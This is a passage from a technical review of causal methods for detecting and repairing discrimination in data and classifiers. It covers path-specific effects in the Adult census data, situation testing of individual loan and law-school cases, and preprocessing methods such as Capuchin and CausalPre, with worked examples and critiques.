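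Nabi and Shpitser also analysed Adult, using a graph that they drew themselves and that allows for an unrecorded common cause of marital status and income. They treated the direct arrow from sex to income and the paths through marital status as a single discriminatory effect. They found that a woman's odds of a high income would be 3.16 times as high if she were a man and had the marital status she would have had as a man. About 11% of women in Adult have high incomes, so the share would rise by 17 points to roughly 28%. That rise is fairly close to Zhang and colleagues' two figures combined, but both studies used the same file, so any problem with how its records were selected would affect both.

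Nabi and Shpitser then trained a model with this odds ratio held between 0.95 and 1.05. Its accuracy was 72%, compared with 82% for the unconstrained model. Part of the drop occurs because the constrained model does not use each person's recorded marital status, education or job, and instead averages over the values that these would have in a fair world.

### When the indirect effect cannot be calculated

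If the analyst treats education, not marital status, as the redlining attribute, only the routes from sex to income that pass through education count as discriminatory. In the learned graph for Adult, sex affects marital status, which affects income both through education and by other routes. To calculate the indirect effect, the analyst would have to give each woman the marital status she would have had as a man on the routes through education, and her actual marital status on all the others.

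No dataset can show what the same person's marital status would be both as a man and as a woman. Suppose 60% of a group would be married if they were men and 50% if they were women. Even if the records establish both percentages, the share who would be married in both cases could be anywhere from 10% to 50%. An attribute that would have to take two values at once is called a recanting witness, and the graph around it is called the kite pattern. A path-specific effect is identifiable, meaning computable from the data given the graph, only if there is no such attribute. The direct effect always meets this condition because the direct arrow doesn't pass through any other attribute.

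In the 2017 paper, Zhang and colleagues dealt with the kite pattern by deleting arrows into the decision until it disappeared, then repairing the data using the altered graph. Nabi and Shpitser called this "redefining success", because a repair that works in a graph the analyst believes to be false offers no assurance about the real world. They suggested three alternatives for effects that cannot be identified:

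- collect data on whatever is missing
- measure a wider set of paths that is identifiable, which gives a safe upper limit only if all the paths push in the same direction
- calculate bounds

In the 2019 version, Zhang and colleagues chose to calculate bounds. Where the decision rate depends on a value that the data cannot determine, the upper bound uses the highest rate that any possible value would give, and the lower bound uses the lowest. They calculated bounds for five other attributes in Adult, treating each in turn as the only redlining attribute.

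| Redlining attribute | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Education | −11.4 points | +36.1 points |
| Occupation | −6.9 | +3.9 |
| Working hours | −2.7 | +7.2 |
| Type of employer | −1.4 | +1.6 |
| Family relationship | −8.6 | +1.5 |

The upper bounds for occupation, type of employer and family relationship are below 5 points, so Zhang and colleagues rule out indirect discrimination through any of these. That conclusion holds for discrimination against women, but ruling out discrimination against men requires a second pair of bounds, which they do not report. The results for education and working hours are inconclusive, and the range for education is more than twice as wide as the raw gap between men and women. The bounds are loose because they use the most extreme rates regardless of how common the corresponding values are.

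The small effect through family relationship is surprising because this attribute overlaps heavily with marital status. It records whether someone is a husband, a wife or unmarried, among other values. The effect is at most 1.5 points through relationship and 17.5 points through marital status. The graph places marital status earlier, so the analysis attributes to it almost all of the effect that the two attributes share. An analyst who had named "relationship" as the redlining attribute would have found no indirect discrimination in the same records.

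### Repairing the data

The repair works like MGraph, altering only the decision's probabilities, but it has different constraints. It looks for the new probabilities P′ that solve this problem, where v stands for a combination of values of all the attributes:

minimise Σ [P′(v) − P(v)]²

subject to direct effect ≤ threshold and indirect effect ≤ threshold, in both directions

MGraph had to bring every cell below the threshold, while this repair constrains only the averages, so large gaps can remain in individual cells.

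Zhang and colleagues compared it with local massaging, local preferential sampling and disparate impact removal, a method that alters the other attributes until they no longer reveal a person's sex. Effects in the table are in percentage points. Distortion is a chi-squared statistic, in tens of thousands, that measures how much the new data differ from the old.

| | Adult: direct | Adult: indirect | Adult: distortion | Dutch: direct | Dutch: indirect | Dutch: distortion |
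|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 2.5 | 17.5 | – | 22.0 | 0.1 | – |
| Path-specific repair | 1.3 | 4.9 | 1.04 | 4.9 | 0.1 | 1.10 |
| Disparate impact removal | 0.1 | 5.0 | 4.96 | 0.0 | −0.1 | 4.60 |
| Local massaging | −14.2 | 28.8 | 1.92 | −8.1 | 0.1 | 4.08 |
| Local preferential sampling | −14.2 | 17.4 | 1.29 | −10.0 | 0.1 | 1.74 |

The path-specific repair leaves an indirect effect of 4.9 points in Adult, just under the threshold set by its constraints. Tightening the threshold to 2.5 points raises the distortion in Adult from 1.04 to 1.25, and loosening it to 10 points lowers the distortion to 0.82.

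The two local methods overcorrect for direct discrimination, creating a direct effect of 8 to 14 points in women's favour. In the Adult dataset, massaging also increases the indirect effect. But both methods were designed to preserve differences that a legitimate attribute explains, not to block the influence of one particular attribute.

The path-specific repair's advantage over preferential sampling in Adult is less certain than it appears from the table. In a 2016 preprint, Zhang and colleagues also used the 65,123-record version of Adult and reported a distortion of 1.62 for their repair, worse than preferential sampling's 1.29. The published paper uses 48,842 records and gives 1.04 for their repair, but its figures for the two local methods are the same as in the preprint. Chi-squared grows with the number of records, so if those figures still come from the larger file, preferential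 sampling would score about 0.97 on the smaller one, slightly better than the path-specific repair.

When education is the redlining attribute and the indirect effect can only be bounded, the repair can keep the upper bound below the threshold. This gave a distortion of 1.11, compared with 1.50 for deleting arrows. Deleting arrows removed the whole indirect effect, which was more than the threshold required.

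### A third component: spurious effects

The formulas above assume that nothing in the graph causes the protected attribute. That is reasonable for sex but less so for race or religion, which can share causes with the decision. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) gives birthplace as an example of such a shared cause. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues proposed adjusting for recorded common causes by calculating the effects among people with the same values of those causes, then averaging the results.

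Junzhe Zhang and Elias Bareinboim, working separately from Lu Zhang's group, had made this part of the gap a measure of its own in 2018. Their spurious effect is the gap that would remain between two groups if everyone in both had the same value of the protected attribute. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, sets out their formula for the total gap. With women as the baseline group, it is:

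total gap = direct effect (women to men) − indirect effect (men to women) − spurious effect (men to women)

Reversing the direction of the last two terms makes the parts add up exactly. At Berkeley, if we assume no common causes, giving the men the women's choice of departments lowers the men's rate by 14.3 points, so the formula gives −0.1 − (−14.3) − 0 = 14.2. A second version of the formula starts from the men and gives 0 + 21.3 − 7.1 = 14.2. Both are correct, so the 14.2-point gap has two exact breakdowns with different direct effects.

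*Causal Fairness Analysis* (Plečko and Bareinboim, 2022) builds a general method on this decomposition. Its standard fairness model sorts attributes into four groups: the protected attribute, the outcome, the mediators and the possible common causes. The analyst does not need to know which mediator affects which, and so avoids much of the uncertainty in a learned graph. However, the method gives a single indirect effect for all the mediators together, so the analyst cannot separate the part that passes through marital status from the part that passes through working hours. The analyst must still decide whether an attribute is a mediator or a common cause.

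Those decisions can change the result greatly. *Automatic Causal Fairness Analysis with LLM-Generated Reporting* (2026) decomposed the gap in Adult under its own causal assumptions and attributed about 16 of the roughly 19 points to the direct effect. Zhang and colleagues estimated the direct effect at 2.5 points. Leaving marital status out of the mediators could produce a difference of this size, because its influence would then be counted in the direct effect.

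*Causal Bias Detection in Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses the same decomposition to trace how a gap between groups in real data changes in a generative model's output, and how much of that change comes from direct, indirect and spurious effects.

### Choosing the redlining attributes

The Adult file contains no evidence that marital status is a redlining attribute. Žliobaitė and colleagues tested it as a legitimate explanation for differences in income. If it is labelled legitimate and there is no other redlining attribute, the indirect effect is zero by definition, and Adult passes both of the published tests for discrimination against women. In the Berkeley data, relabelling department as legitimate removes 21.3 points.

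The right label depends on the decision as well as the attribute. Nabi and Shpitser give the example of a construction firm that tests applicants' strength. Sex affects the results, but the firm can defend using them, whereas an accountancy firm could not. They also consider it wrong for an applicant's sex or number of children to influence the hiring decision, since women's careers should not suffer because they bear children.

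In *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017) describe two opposite starting points. A sceptic treats every path from the protected attribute to the decision as discriminatory unless it passes through a "resolving" variable, one whose use is acceptable even though the protected attribute affects it. Someone with the "benevolent" viewpoint accepts every path unless it passes through a proxy, such as a name that reveals race. The difference matters most for attributes that nobody has labelled as resolving variables or proxies. In Adult, a sceptic would count occupation and working hours as routes for discrimination until someone justified their use, while Zhang and colleagues ignore any indirect route that does not contain a named redlining attribute.

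The two viewpoints also disagree about paths that contain both a redlining attribute and a justified one. If married women work shorter hours and employers are entitled to pay by the hour, sex → marital status → working hours → income is such a path. Zhang and colleagues count it as indirect discrimination, but the sceptic accepts it because it passes through working hours, which justify the difference in pay. Some of the 17.5 points may come from paths like this, and the published figure does not separate them.

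Kilbertus and colleagues also define proxy discrimination in terms of changes to the proxy rather than to race or sex. A model is free of it if setting the proxy to a different value would not change the distribution of the model's predictions. Deleting the proxy from the model may not be enough, because the proxy can still affect predictions through other features. If each unit of the proxy raises another feature by 2, and the model adds 3 to its score for each unit of that feature, the model must also subtract 6 for each unit of the proxy to cancel this effect. Their procedures for removing proxy discrimination rely on assumptions such as linearity. Zhang and colleagues object to that restriction, and to criteria that can detect discrimination but not measure its size.

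More data would not determine the labels, and may not show whether a model discriminates even once the labels are fixed. Kilbertus and colleagues prove that two causal graphs can produce the same joint distribution of protected attribute, features, outcome and prediction even though only one involves discrimination. Their proof uses distributions that violate faithfulness, but they argue that such distributions arise naturally when people design predictors.

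Plečko and Bareinboim leave the choice to the legal idea of business necessity, which allows an employer or lender to use attributes relevant to the business. *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity* (2023) requires each of the direct, indirect and spurious effects to be zero unless business necessity covers it. This rule is too coarse for a lender that uses both income and postcode, since both belong to the indirect effect. *PopResume* (2026), which tests AI models that screen job applications, therefore splits the indirect effect into a business-necessity part and a redlining part.

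Other recent work makes the choice less visible. *Decomposing Discrimination* (2026) separates a credit model's direct use of race or gender from effects that pass through applicants' finances, which it says the model "legitimately considers". Under that description, an indirect effect shows how past inequality shaped applicants' finances, and the lender's choice of criteria is no longer in question. *Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems* (2026) notes that path-specific fairness leaves institutions to decide which paths are admissible. A bank under investigation for redlining could therefore clear itself, without changing any of its decisions, by declaring postcode a legitimate measure of risk.

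## Loan and law school applicants: testing one person's case

Path-specific effects are averages over a whole dataset, so they don't show whether a bank that rejected a particular woman's loan application would have approved it if she had been a man. In the United States and the European Union, investigators look into individual complaints like hers using situation testing, which Zhang and Wu describe. They send out pairs of testers who resemble the complainant and differ from each other only in the protected attribute, for instance a man and a woman with equivalent CVs applying for the same job. If the employer treats the two differently, that is evidence of discrimination. Researchers who have only records of past decisions look for testers among the people who have already applied.

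### Finding neighbours in the records

Luong, Ruggieri and Turini (2011), in *k-NN as an implementation of situation testing for discrimination discovery and prevention*, used k nearest neighbours, a standard method that finds the k records most similar to a given one. For a woman whom the bank refused, the test has four steps:

1. Measure her distance from every other applicant, ignoring sex and the decision.
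2. Take the k nearest women and the k nearest men.
3. Subtract the men's refusal rate from the women's.
4. If the gap is above a chosen threshold, label her refusal as discriminatory.

The distance between two people is the average of their differences on each attribute. For a numeric attribute such as income, the difference is the gap between their values divided by the attribute's range in the dataset. For a categorical attribute such as housing, it is 0 if their values match and 1 if they don't.

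Suppose the woman earns $40,000, has been in her job for 6 years and rents her home. Incomes in the file span $100,000 and time in the job spans 40 years.

| | Income | Years in job | Housing | Distance from her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man 1 | $42,000 | 8 | Owns | (0.02 + 0.05 + 1) ÷ 3 = 0.36 |
| Man 2 | $70,000 | 26 | Rents | (0.30 + 0.50 + 0) ÷ 3 = 0.27 |

If the bank refused 8 of the 10 nearest women and 3 of the 10 nearest men, the gap is 50 percentage points and the test flags her case. For preprocessing, Luong and colleagues reverse the flagged decisions, then train a model on the changed data.

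A weakness of the distances in the table is that a mismatch in housing weighs as much as the entire range of incomes. Man 2 therefore counts as more similar to her than man 1, although he earns $30,000 more. If the bank cares a lot about income and little about housing, the men rated most similar to her may be people it had good reason to treat differently.

### Similarity from the causal graph

Zhang, Wu and Wu (2016), in *Situation Testing-Based Discrimination Discovery*, use a causal graph to correct this. Their distance includes only the decision's direct causes other than the protected attribute, and weights each one by its estimated effect on the decision:

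distance = Σ (effect on the approval rate × difference between the two values)

The effect is the change in the approval rate if we switched that attribute from one person's value to the other's and held everything else fixed. Suppose years in the job is not a direct cause. Owning instead of renting adds 2 points to the approval rate, earning $42,000 instead of $40,000 adds 1 point, and earning $70,000 adds 40. Man 1's distance is then 0.01 × 0.02 + 0.02 × 1 ≈ 0.02 and man 2's is 0.40 × 0.30 = 0.12, so man 1 is now the closer match.

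The weights can also assign different distances to evenly spaced values. In an example from Zhang and Wu, a university admits half the applicants with a score of A, half of those with a B and none of those with a C. An ordinary distance puts B midway between A and C, but B is much closer to A in its effect on admission. The weight can vary with the person's other attributes too, since a B may matter more in one major than in another.

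The test uses only direct causes for the same reason the partition does. The search therefore starts in the applicant's own cell of the partition and moves outwards only if that cell has too few people.

Another option is to learn the weights without a causal graph. *From Laws to Algorithms Detecting Unfairness in Machine Learning Models* (2024) describes an algorithm by Lenders and Calders that learns a weighted distance from the data. The paper presents the need for a distance function as a drawback of testing individuals.

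Zhang and colleagues report good accuracy and efficiency on a real dataset. The accuracy of any such test is hard to establish, because real records don't show which refusals were discriminatory. Like partitioning by direct causes, the method covers only direct discrimination, so it would miss redlining by postcode.

### The applicant as she would have been

A man with the same salary may not be the right comparison for a female applicant. If being a woman lowered her salary, matching on salary ignores that disadvantage. *Counterfactual Situation Testing* (Alvarez and Ruggieri, 2023) therefore compares women similar to the applicant with men similar to the man she would have been.

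Constructing this counterpart requires a structural causal model, which has an equation for each attribute as well as a graph. The calculation has three steps:

1. Work out from the applicant's record which part of each value the equations leave unexplained. This part is personal to her.
2. Change her sex in the model.
3. Recalculate every attribute that sex influences, keeping the personal part the same.

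Alvarez and Ruggieri (2025) tried this on 5,000 simulated loan applicants in the longer version of *Counterfactual Situation Testing*. The bank approves anyone whose salary plus five times their account balance exceeds $225,000. It ignores sex, but in the simulation being a woman lowers a person's salary by $15,000 on average and also lowers her balance, partly because of the lower salary.

In one of the researchers' examples, a woman has a salary of $35,000 and a balance of $7,948. Her male counterpart has a salary of $50,796 and a balance of $13,852. He is only an approximation, even though the researchers wrote the simulation's equations themselves, because men in the simulation earn only multiples of $10,000. The bank's formula gives her a total of $74,740 and him $120,056. The bank would refuse both, so her being a woman is not why she was refused.

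### What the two experiments found

The second experiment used 21,790 real applicants from a survey of American law school admissions, but an invented admission rule. The rule admits only the 505 applicants for whom 0.6 times their undergraduate grade average plus 0.4 times their admission test score exceeds 20.8, a cutoff based on the median entrant at Yale.

The table shows how many people were flagged by ordinary situation testing (all else equal) and by the counterfactual version (all else adjusted). Both methods flag a person when the gap is above zero.

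| | Loans: women | Law school: non-white applicants | Law school: women |
|---|---|---|---|
| People tested | 1,712 | about 3,500 | about 9,500 |
| All else equal, 15 neighbours per group | 55 | 33 | 77 |
| All else adjusted, 15 neighbours per group | 288 | 256 | 78 |
| All else equal, 250 neighbours per group | 204 | 78 | 484 |
| All else adjusted, 250 neighbours per group | 534 | 503 | 493 |

The bank treats any man and woman with the same salary and balance identically, so ordinary situation testing should find no cases of discrimination. All 55 cases it does find come from imperfect matching. Alvarez and Ruggieri, however, take the higher counts from the counterfactual version as support for it.

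Under the bank's formula, the women in the flagged comparisons averaged about $224,800, just below the cutoff, and the men averaged about $227,900, just above it. The bank refused 59% of these women and 15% of the men because of this small difference in their finances. Reversing the flagged refusals would give women near the cutoff an advantage over men with the same finances.

Statistical significance is no protection, since 44 of the 55 cases were significant at the 5% level. Alvarez and Ruggieri calculate a lower confidence bound for each gap:

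lower bound = gap − 1.645 × √{[p(1 − p) + r(1 − r)] ÷ k}

Here p and r are the refusal rates among the women and the men. In the example with 8 of 10 women and 3 of 10 men, the lower bound is 18 percentage points. This bound allows for chance, but not for the men being slightly richer. The formula also fails in extreme cases. In one comparison the bank refused all 16 women and none of the 16 men, and the calculated margin of error was zero.

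The counterfactual test has a different problem. Its results don't fully match counterfactual fairness, a widely used definition under which a model must give a person and their counterpart the same decision. By that definition, 376 of the women were denied loans they would have received as men. Comparing 15 neighbours per group, the test flagged 244 of them and missed 132. It also flagged 44 women who had received their loans. This follows from the published averages, because the bank approved all of their counterparts and gave each woman the same decision as her counterpart.

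Alvarez and Ruggieri regard such cases as discrimination that counterfactual fairness overlooks. But the bank did not refuse these 44 women, so their cases are better read as evidence about similar women, some of whom it did refuse.

In the law school experiment, the distance function gives grades and test scores equal weight, but the admission rule depends much more on test scores. The rule multiplies grades by 0.6 and test scores by 0.4, but grades only go up to 4 while test scores go up to 48. Grades can therefore add at most 2.4 points to the total, compared with 19.2 for the test. As a result, the distance function can treat two applicants with the same grades as similar even when their admission totals are far apart. Weighting by causal effect, as Zhang and colleagues do, addresses this mismatch.

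Alvarez and Ruggieri also looked at non-white women. With 15 neighbours per group, the counterfactual version flagged only 8 when it required separate evidence of race and sex discrimination, but 130 when it treated "non-white woman" as a single protected group and compared its members with everyone else. They present this as the first evidence for a concern among legal scholars that EU law recognises only the separate claims and so fails people who face discrimination because of a combination of traits.

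The higher count does not show an added disadvantage from being both non-white and a woman, because most of the 122 women flagged only by the combined test could apparently have brought a claim based on race alone. For these women, the average refusal rates were 93% and 23% in the race comparison, and 96% and 94% in the sex comparison.

### Two ideas of a comparable person

The two versions give different results for the bank in the first loan example, which considered only income. Under the all-else-equal version, that bank does not discriminate. Under the all-else-adjusted version, if race lowered the applicant's income, the applicant should be compared with someone from group A who earns more, and refusing the applicant then counts as potential discrimination.

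Alvarez and Ruggieri designed their test for indirect discrimination under EU law and describe a positive result as prima facie evidence, so the bank could still justify using salary and account balance. The two acknowledge that looking for indirect discrimination in a setting already known to be biased can seem like a self-fulfilling prophecy, but argue that showing the bank's criteria are not neutral is useful.

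However, the test does not separate justified criteria from redlining attributes. An analyst who accepts income as a criterion but objects to postcode would want to adjust only the postcode, whereas the published method adjusts everything that the protected attribute influences. Path-specific effects can separate the two, but only as averages across people. Some scholars also doubt that it makes sense to imagine the same person with a different race.

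### When there are no close neighbours

Both versions need people who are close to the applicant or to her counterpart, and such people become scarcer as the number of attributes grows. Suppose 1,000 men apply and each attribute is an independent yes-or-no question that splits them evenly. With 5 attributes, about 31 men will match a given woman exactly. With 20, probably none will, and the 15 closest men will usually include some who differ from her on five attributes.

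Real datasets can have far more possible combinations of attribute values than records. *Causally Perturbed Fairness Testing* (2025) cites a dataset whose 19 attributes allow about 4 × 10¹⁵ combinations, so even a billion records could cover at most one in four million. Using only the direct causes of the outcome helps if there are few of them, but in the graph that Zhang and colleagues learned for the Adult dataset, all nine other attributes were direct causes of income.

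Increasing k makes the rates steadier but the matches worse. As k grows, the groups eventually include everyone, and the gap becomes the raw difference between men and women that situation testing was meant to improve on. This is why the all-else-equal count for women in the law school data rises from 77 to 484, although the admission rule does not use sex.

An auditor who can run the model that makes the decisions can change the applicant's recorded sex and see whether the output changes. This all-else-equal test doesn't require neighbours. *Causally Perturbed Fairness Testing* belongs to a line of research on searching a model's possible inputs for cases where such a change alters the output. An auditor can't run this test on decisions that people made in the past.

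### How much depends on the equations

The counterpart depends on assumptions that neither the graph nor the data can confirm. Suppose half the women in a file earn $30,000 and half earn $50,000, while half the men earn $40,000 and half earn $60,000. The bank approves anyone earning at least $55,000, so it refuses every woman. Consider two possible sets of equations:

| | Counterpart of a woman earning $30,000 | Counterpart of a woman earning $50,000 |
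|---|---|---|
| Being a man adds $10,000 | $40,000, refused | $60,000, approved |
| Being a man reverses the order | $60,000, approved | $40,000, refused |

Both sets have the same graph and fit the records perfectly, but they imply that opposite halves of the women were discriminated against. Alvarez and Ruggieri rule out the second set by assuming that each value is the sum of an effect of its recorded causes and a personal part that stays the same. This assumption is plausible for salaries. They also assume that the attributes have no hidden common causes, which they admit is difficult to test.

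Alvarez and Ruggieri argue that the people involved in a dispute should agree on a model, and that it then matters less whether the model is true. But the model determines who has a case, so a bank and a complainant would have reason to argue for different equations. Alvarez and Ruggieri leave how to handle several competing models to future work.

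## Changing features as well as decisions, and what happens after training

A model trained on repaired data can still discriminate, even when the data pass the test. Zhang and colleagues found this in 2019 in a follow-up to their path-specific repair. They repaired part of each census file, trained four kinds of classifier on it, and measured the two effects of sex in the predictions for the remaining, unrepaired records. The repair had capped both effects at 5 percentage points. All figures in the table are in percentage points.

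| | Logistic regression | Decision tree | Random forest | Support vector machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult: direct effect | 4.5 | 2.3 | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| Adult: indirect effect | 4.7 | 4.2 | 5.0 | 4.1 |
| Adult: accuracy lost | 0.4 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| Dutch census: direct effect | 5.9 | 10.3 | 9.8 | 9.9 |
| Dutch census: indirect effect | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Dutch census: accuracy lost | 1.5 | 1.1 | 1.6 | 1.6 |

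No effect exceeded the cap in Adult, but in the Dutch census the direct effect exceeded it for all four classifiers and was about 10 points for three of them. Accuracy here means agreement with the recorded outcomes, which still contain the discrimination that the repair targets, so a fairer model should lose some accuracy.

### How a classifier adds discrimination

Most classifiers turn a probability into a yes or a no. Suppose that, among people with the same qualifications, 52% of men and 48% of women have positive decisions in the repaired data, a 4-point gap that passes the test. A classifier that uses sex and always predicts the more likely outcome will accept all of these men and reject all of these women, a gap of 100 points.

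Zhang, Wu and Wu, in *Achieving Non-Discrimination in Prediction* (2018), put this into a formula:

gap in predictions = gap in training data + error bias

error bias = (men's false positives − men's false negatives) − (women's false positives − women's false negatives)

Each kind of error is measured as a share of everyone in that group. In the example, 48% of the men are false positives and 48% of the women are false negatives, so the gap is 4 + 48 + 48 = 100 points.

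The formula is exact for the people in the training data. For new applicants from the same population, the 2018 paper proves that the gap is no larger than the sum in the formula plus a margin, with a probability that rises with the number of records. This bound can be very loose because it allows for every classifier the training algorithm could have chosen. A decision tree with ten yes-or-no inputs and no size limit could be any of 2¹⁰²⁴ classifiers. With that many possible classifiers and 10,000 records, the bound guarantees nothing unless the margin exceeds 50 points. In the paper's simulations, the average gap for the whole population was within 1 point of the average gap in the training data, so the formula is more useful in practice than the bound.

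The paper's correction has two phases:

1. Change decisions in the training data until the gap is within the threshold.
2. Train a classifier. If the gap plus the error bias is over the threshold, flip some of its predictions at random, with a different probability for each group.

Zhang and colleagues tested it on artificial records from a causal model they had learned from Adult. Sex had a total effect of 13 points in this model, and they counted all of it as discrimination. Massaging removed almost the whole gap from the training data, but a decision tree's predictions still had a gap of 6.1 to 6.8 points. Flipping reduced this gap to between 1.3 and 1.6 points. However, the second phase requires the lender to know each applicant's sex and may give two identical men different answers.

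When Zhang and colleagues used disparate impact removal instead of massaging, the gap in predictions was 9.2 to 10.7 points, even after they had corrected the classifier. The model had learned from altered attributes, but new applicants arrived with unaltered ones. From this, Zhang's team concludes that preprocessing should change only the decisions. However, disparate impact removal was not a fair test of that rule, because its designers meant analysts to transform new data too, as Salimi, Rodriguez and colleagues (2019) point out in *Capuchin*. The experiment supports a weaker rule, that an analyst who alters attributes in the training data must also alter them for new applicants.

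### Repairing a database without a graph

The Capuchin system repairs data without a causal graph. The analyst sorts the attributes into admissible ones, through which the protected attribute is allowed to influence the decision, and inadmissible ones. Kilbertus and colleagues call admissible attributes resolving variables. Capuchin then adds and deletes records until, among records with the same admissible values, the decision is independent of the protected attribute and all the inadmissible ones. Salimi and colleagues prove that a classifier that closely reproduces the probabilities in the repaired data is fair, in the sense that the protected attribute can affect its predictions only through admissible attributes.

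Their smallest example uses abstract letters. Translated into admissions to one department, it looks like this:

| | Original records | Repaired records |
|---|---|---|
| Men admitted | 2 | 2 |
| Men refused | 3 | 2 |
| Women admitted | 0 | 1 |
| Women refused | 2 | 1 |

The repair deletes one refused man and one refused woman and adds an admitted woman, which brings both admission rates to 50%. The stated aim is to make as few changes as possible, but this repair makes three when two would be enough. Deleting either both women or both admitted men would satisfy the condition. A repair that minimises changes can therefore remove the evidence of discrimination by deleting people, especially in small cells.

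Finding the smallest repair is NP-hard, so no known method does it quickly for every dataset. Salimi and colleagues used three approaches:

- A MaxSAT solver, which looks for the best way to satisfy a long list of logical conditions, decides which records to keep. It can also make a partial repair.
- Matrix factorisation finds a nearby table of counts in which the decision is independent of the other attributes.
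- Independent coupling gives everyone in a cell the same chance of a positive decision, namely the cell's overall rate.

In their experiment on Adult, Salimi and colleagues treated marital status as inadmissible and attributes such as education, occupation and working hours as admissible. They repaired only the training data. They measured discrimination by comparing the odds of a positive prediction for men and women with the same admissible attributes. The partial MaxSAT repair removed almost half of the discrimination in predictions and lowered accuracy by 1%. The discrimination that remained after the repairs generally favoured women and in most cases was not statistically significant. Salimi and colleagues also say that Adult records household income for married people. If so, part of the influence of marital status in the dataset comes from how the survey counted income.

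The proof that fairness carries over to new applicants requires that the repair leave the mix of protected and inadmissible attributes unchanged within each admissible cell. Independent coupling does this exactly, because it changes only which people get which decisions. The other two approaches do it approximately. Zhang and colleagues had earlier derived a similar rule in a different way.

Working without a graph is risky when something relevant is missing from the records. Salimi and colleagues describe a college whose two departments admit applicants purely on their qualifications. Half of each sex is qualified. With 100 women and 100 men, their admission rates give:

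| | Women admitted | Men admitted |
|---|---|---|
| Department A | 40 of 50 (80%) | 10 of 10 (100%) |
| Department B | 10 of 50 (20%) | 40 of 90 (44%) |
| Both | 50 of 100 (50%) | 50 of 100 (50%) |

Women do worse in each department only because qualified men and women chose departments differently. Kruskal raised this problem about Berkeley. Salimi and colleagues' causal definition correctly classifies the college as fair, but their repair would still change its records if department were admissible and nobody had recorded qualifications. Independent coupling would set the admission rate at 83% for everyone in department A and 36% for everyone in department B. Although the college had treated everyone alike, the repaired records would show 60% of women and 40% of men admitted, a gap of 19 points before rounding.

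### Moving people to the same rank

*Fair Data Adaptation with Quantile Preservation* (Plečko and Meinshausen, 2019) changes the attributes themselves, and it does need the causal graph. The method takes one group as the reference and gives each member of the other group the values she would supposedly have had in the reference group. It goes through the attributes in causal order, so that causes come before effects.

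Suppose men are the reference group, sex affects education and salary, education affects salary, and education and salary both affect whether a person repays a loan. A woman with 14 years of education and a salary of $42,000 has more education than 60% of women and earns more than 70% of women with the same education.

1. A man with more education than 60% of men has 15 years, so her adapted education is 15 years.
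2. Among men with 15 years of education, someone who earns more than 70% of them earns $55,000. That becomes her adapted salary.
3. The method adapts her repayment record in the same way, given her new education and salary.

If the analyst treats education as a resolving variable, the woman keeps her 14 years of education, and step 2 uses the salaries of men with the same amount.

The method assumes that a woman would have had the same rank among men as she has among women. No data can test this. In the earlier example with two possible sets of salary equations, making this assumption means choosing the set in which being a man adds $10,000. But Plečko and Meinshausen prove that even if the assumption is wrong, any model that uses the adapted attributes will produce the same distribution of predictions for both groups, apart from differences due to resolving variables. The assumption matters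 only for claims about individuals. The guarantee for groups still requires the right graph, with no hidden common causes.

Adapting the attributes but not the outcomes can bring the discrimination back. In one of the paper's examples, sex affects two attributes, and only the first affects the outcome. The second is a resolving variable, so it is not adapted. Once the first attribute no longer reveals anyone's sex, a model trained on the original outcomes uses the second as a proxy for sex. Adapting the outcomes too prevents this.

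Even then, cut-offs cause problems, as they did in the Dutch census. In another example, the average predicted probabilities for men and women differ by 16 percentage points because of a resolving variable. Using a 50% cut-off to turn these probabilities into yes-or-no predictions widens the gap to almost 100 points. Plečko and Meinshausen therefore limit the gap in predicted probabilities rather than in the final decisions.

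When an attribute has few values, the method has to choose at random which records to change. If 50% of men and 40% of women have a degree, it randomly picks one in six of the women without a degree and records them as having one, so two women whose records were identical can end up with different ones.

Even without a lottery, the results can look odd. In records used to evaluate COMPAS, Plečko and Meinshausen adapted the criminal histories of non-white men to those of white defendants. One man's 17 prior offences became 13. Another man's 20 became 11 and his two juvenile felonies were removed, so the man with the longer record ended up with the shorter one. This happened because the method ranked the second man among people with similar juvenile records, then moved him to the same rank among white defendants without juvenile felonies.

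Because of how the Adult data were sampled, the women in them are more likely than the men to be in their early twenties and more likely to be black. Sex cannot have caused these differences, so Plečko and Meinshausen kept only white people and matched the men to the women by age, leaving 26,052 records. On these records, none of the other methods they compared did better than theirs on both accuracy and the gap in predictions. On the COMPAS records, an older method that gives each record a weight did slightly better on both. *Causal Fair Machine Learning via Rank-Preserving Interventional Distributions* (2023) develops a method similar to Plečko and Meinshausen's, which matches ranks among people with the same values of recorded common causes.

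### Generating a new dataset

Recent work also tries to handle many more attributes. Zheng, Jiang and Tan (2025), in *CausalPre*, replace the training data with synthetic records drawn from this distribution:

P′(record) = P(all attributes except the decision) × P(decision | admissible and neutral attributes)

Neutral attributes are those with no bearing on fairness. Like MGraph, the method changes only the decision's factor, but it uses the admissible and neutral attributes most strongly associated with the decision, so it doesn't need a graph to find the decision's direct causes.

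The first factor is too large to estimate directly. For example, twenty attributes with ten values each have 10²⁰ combinations. CausalPre therefore divides the attributes into small overlapping groups, keeping strongly associated attributes together, and generates the values one group at a time.

On a US census file with 196,130 records and 28 attributes, CausalPre took less than two minutes. It reduced discrimination in predictions by 77% for logistic regression, 69% for a random forest and 59% for a neural network. The models' ability to rank positive cases above negative ones fell by less than 0.7%. Capuchin's MaxSAT version had not finished after eight hours. Its matrix factorisation version ran out of memory on simulated data with 20 attributes, while CausalPre handled 70 attributes.

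Between 23% and 41% of the measured discrimination therefore remained, although the synthetic decisions depended on the protected attribute only through permitted attributes. Zheng and colleagues suggest that more powerful models pick up finer correlations, including spurious ones. They also tried mixing the fair distribution with the original to preserve more accuracy. On the two census files, discrimination could persist even when the fair distribution made up 99% of the mixture.

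CausalPre is also no safer than Capuchin when a common cause is missing. At the college with unrecorded qualifications, its formula gives the same 83% and 36% admission rates and so creates the same 19-point gap.

### What each method needs

| Method | What it changes | Causal knowledge required | New applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path-specific repair | Decisions | Full graph, plus redlining attributes | No change |
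| Relabelling and random flips | Decisions, then predictions | Nothing causes the protected attribute | Random flips, at a different rate for each group |
| Capuchin | Whole records | Admissible and inadmissible attributes | No change |
| Fair data adaptation | One group's attributes and decisions | Full graph, plus resolving variables | Same adaptation as in training |
| CausalPre | The whole dataset | Admissible, inadmissible and neutral attributes | No change |

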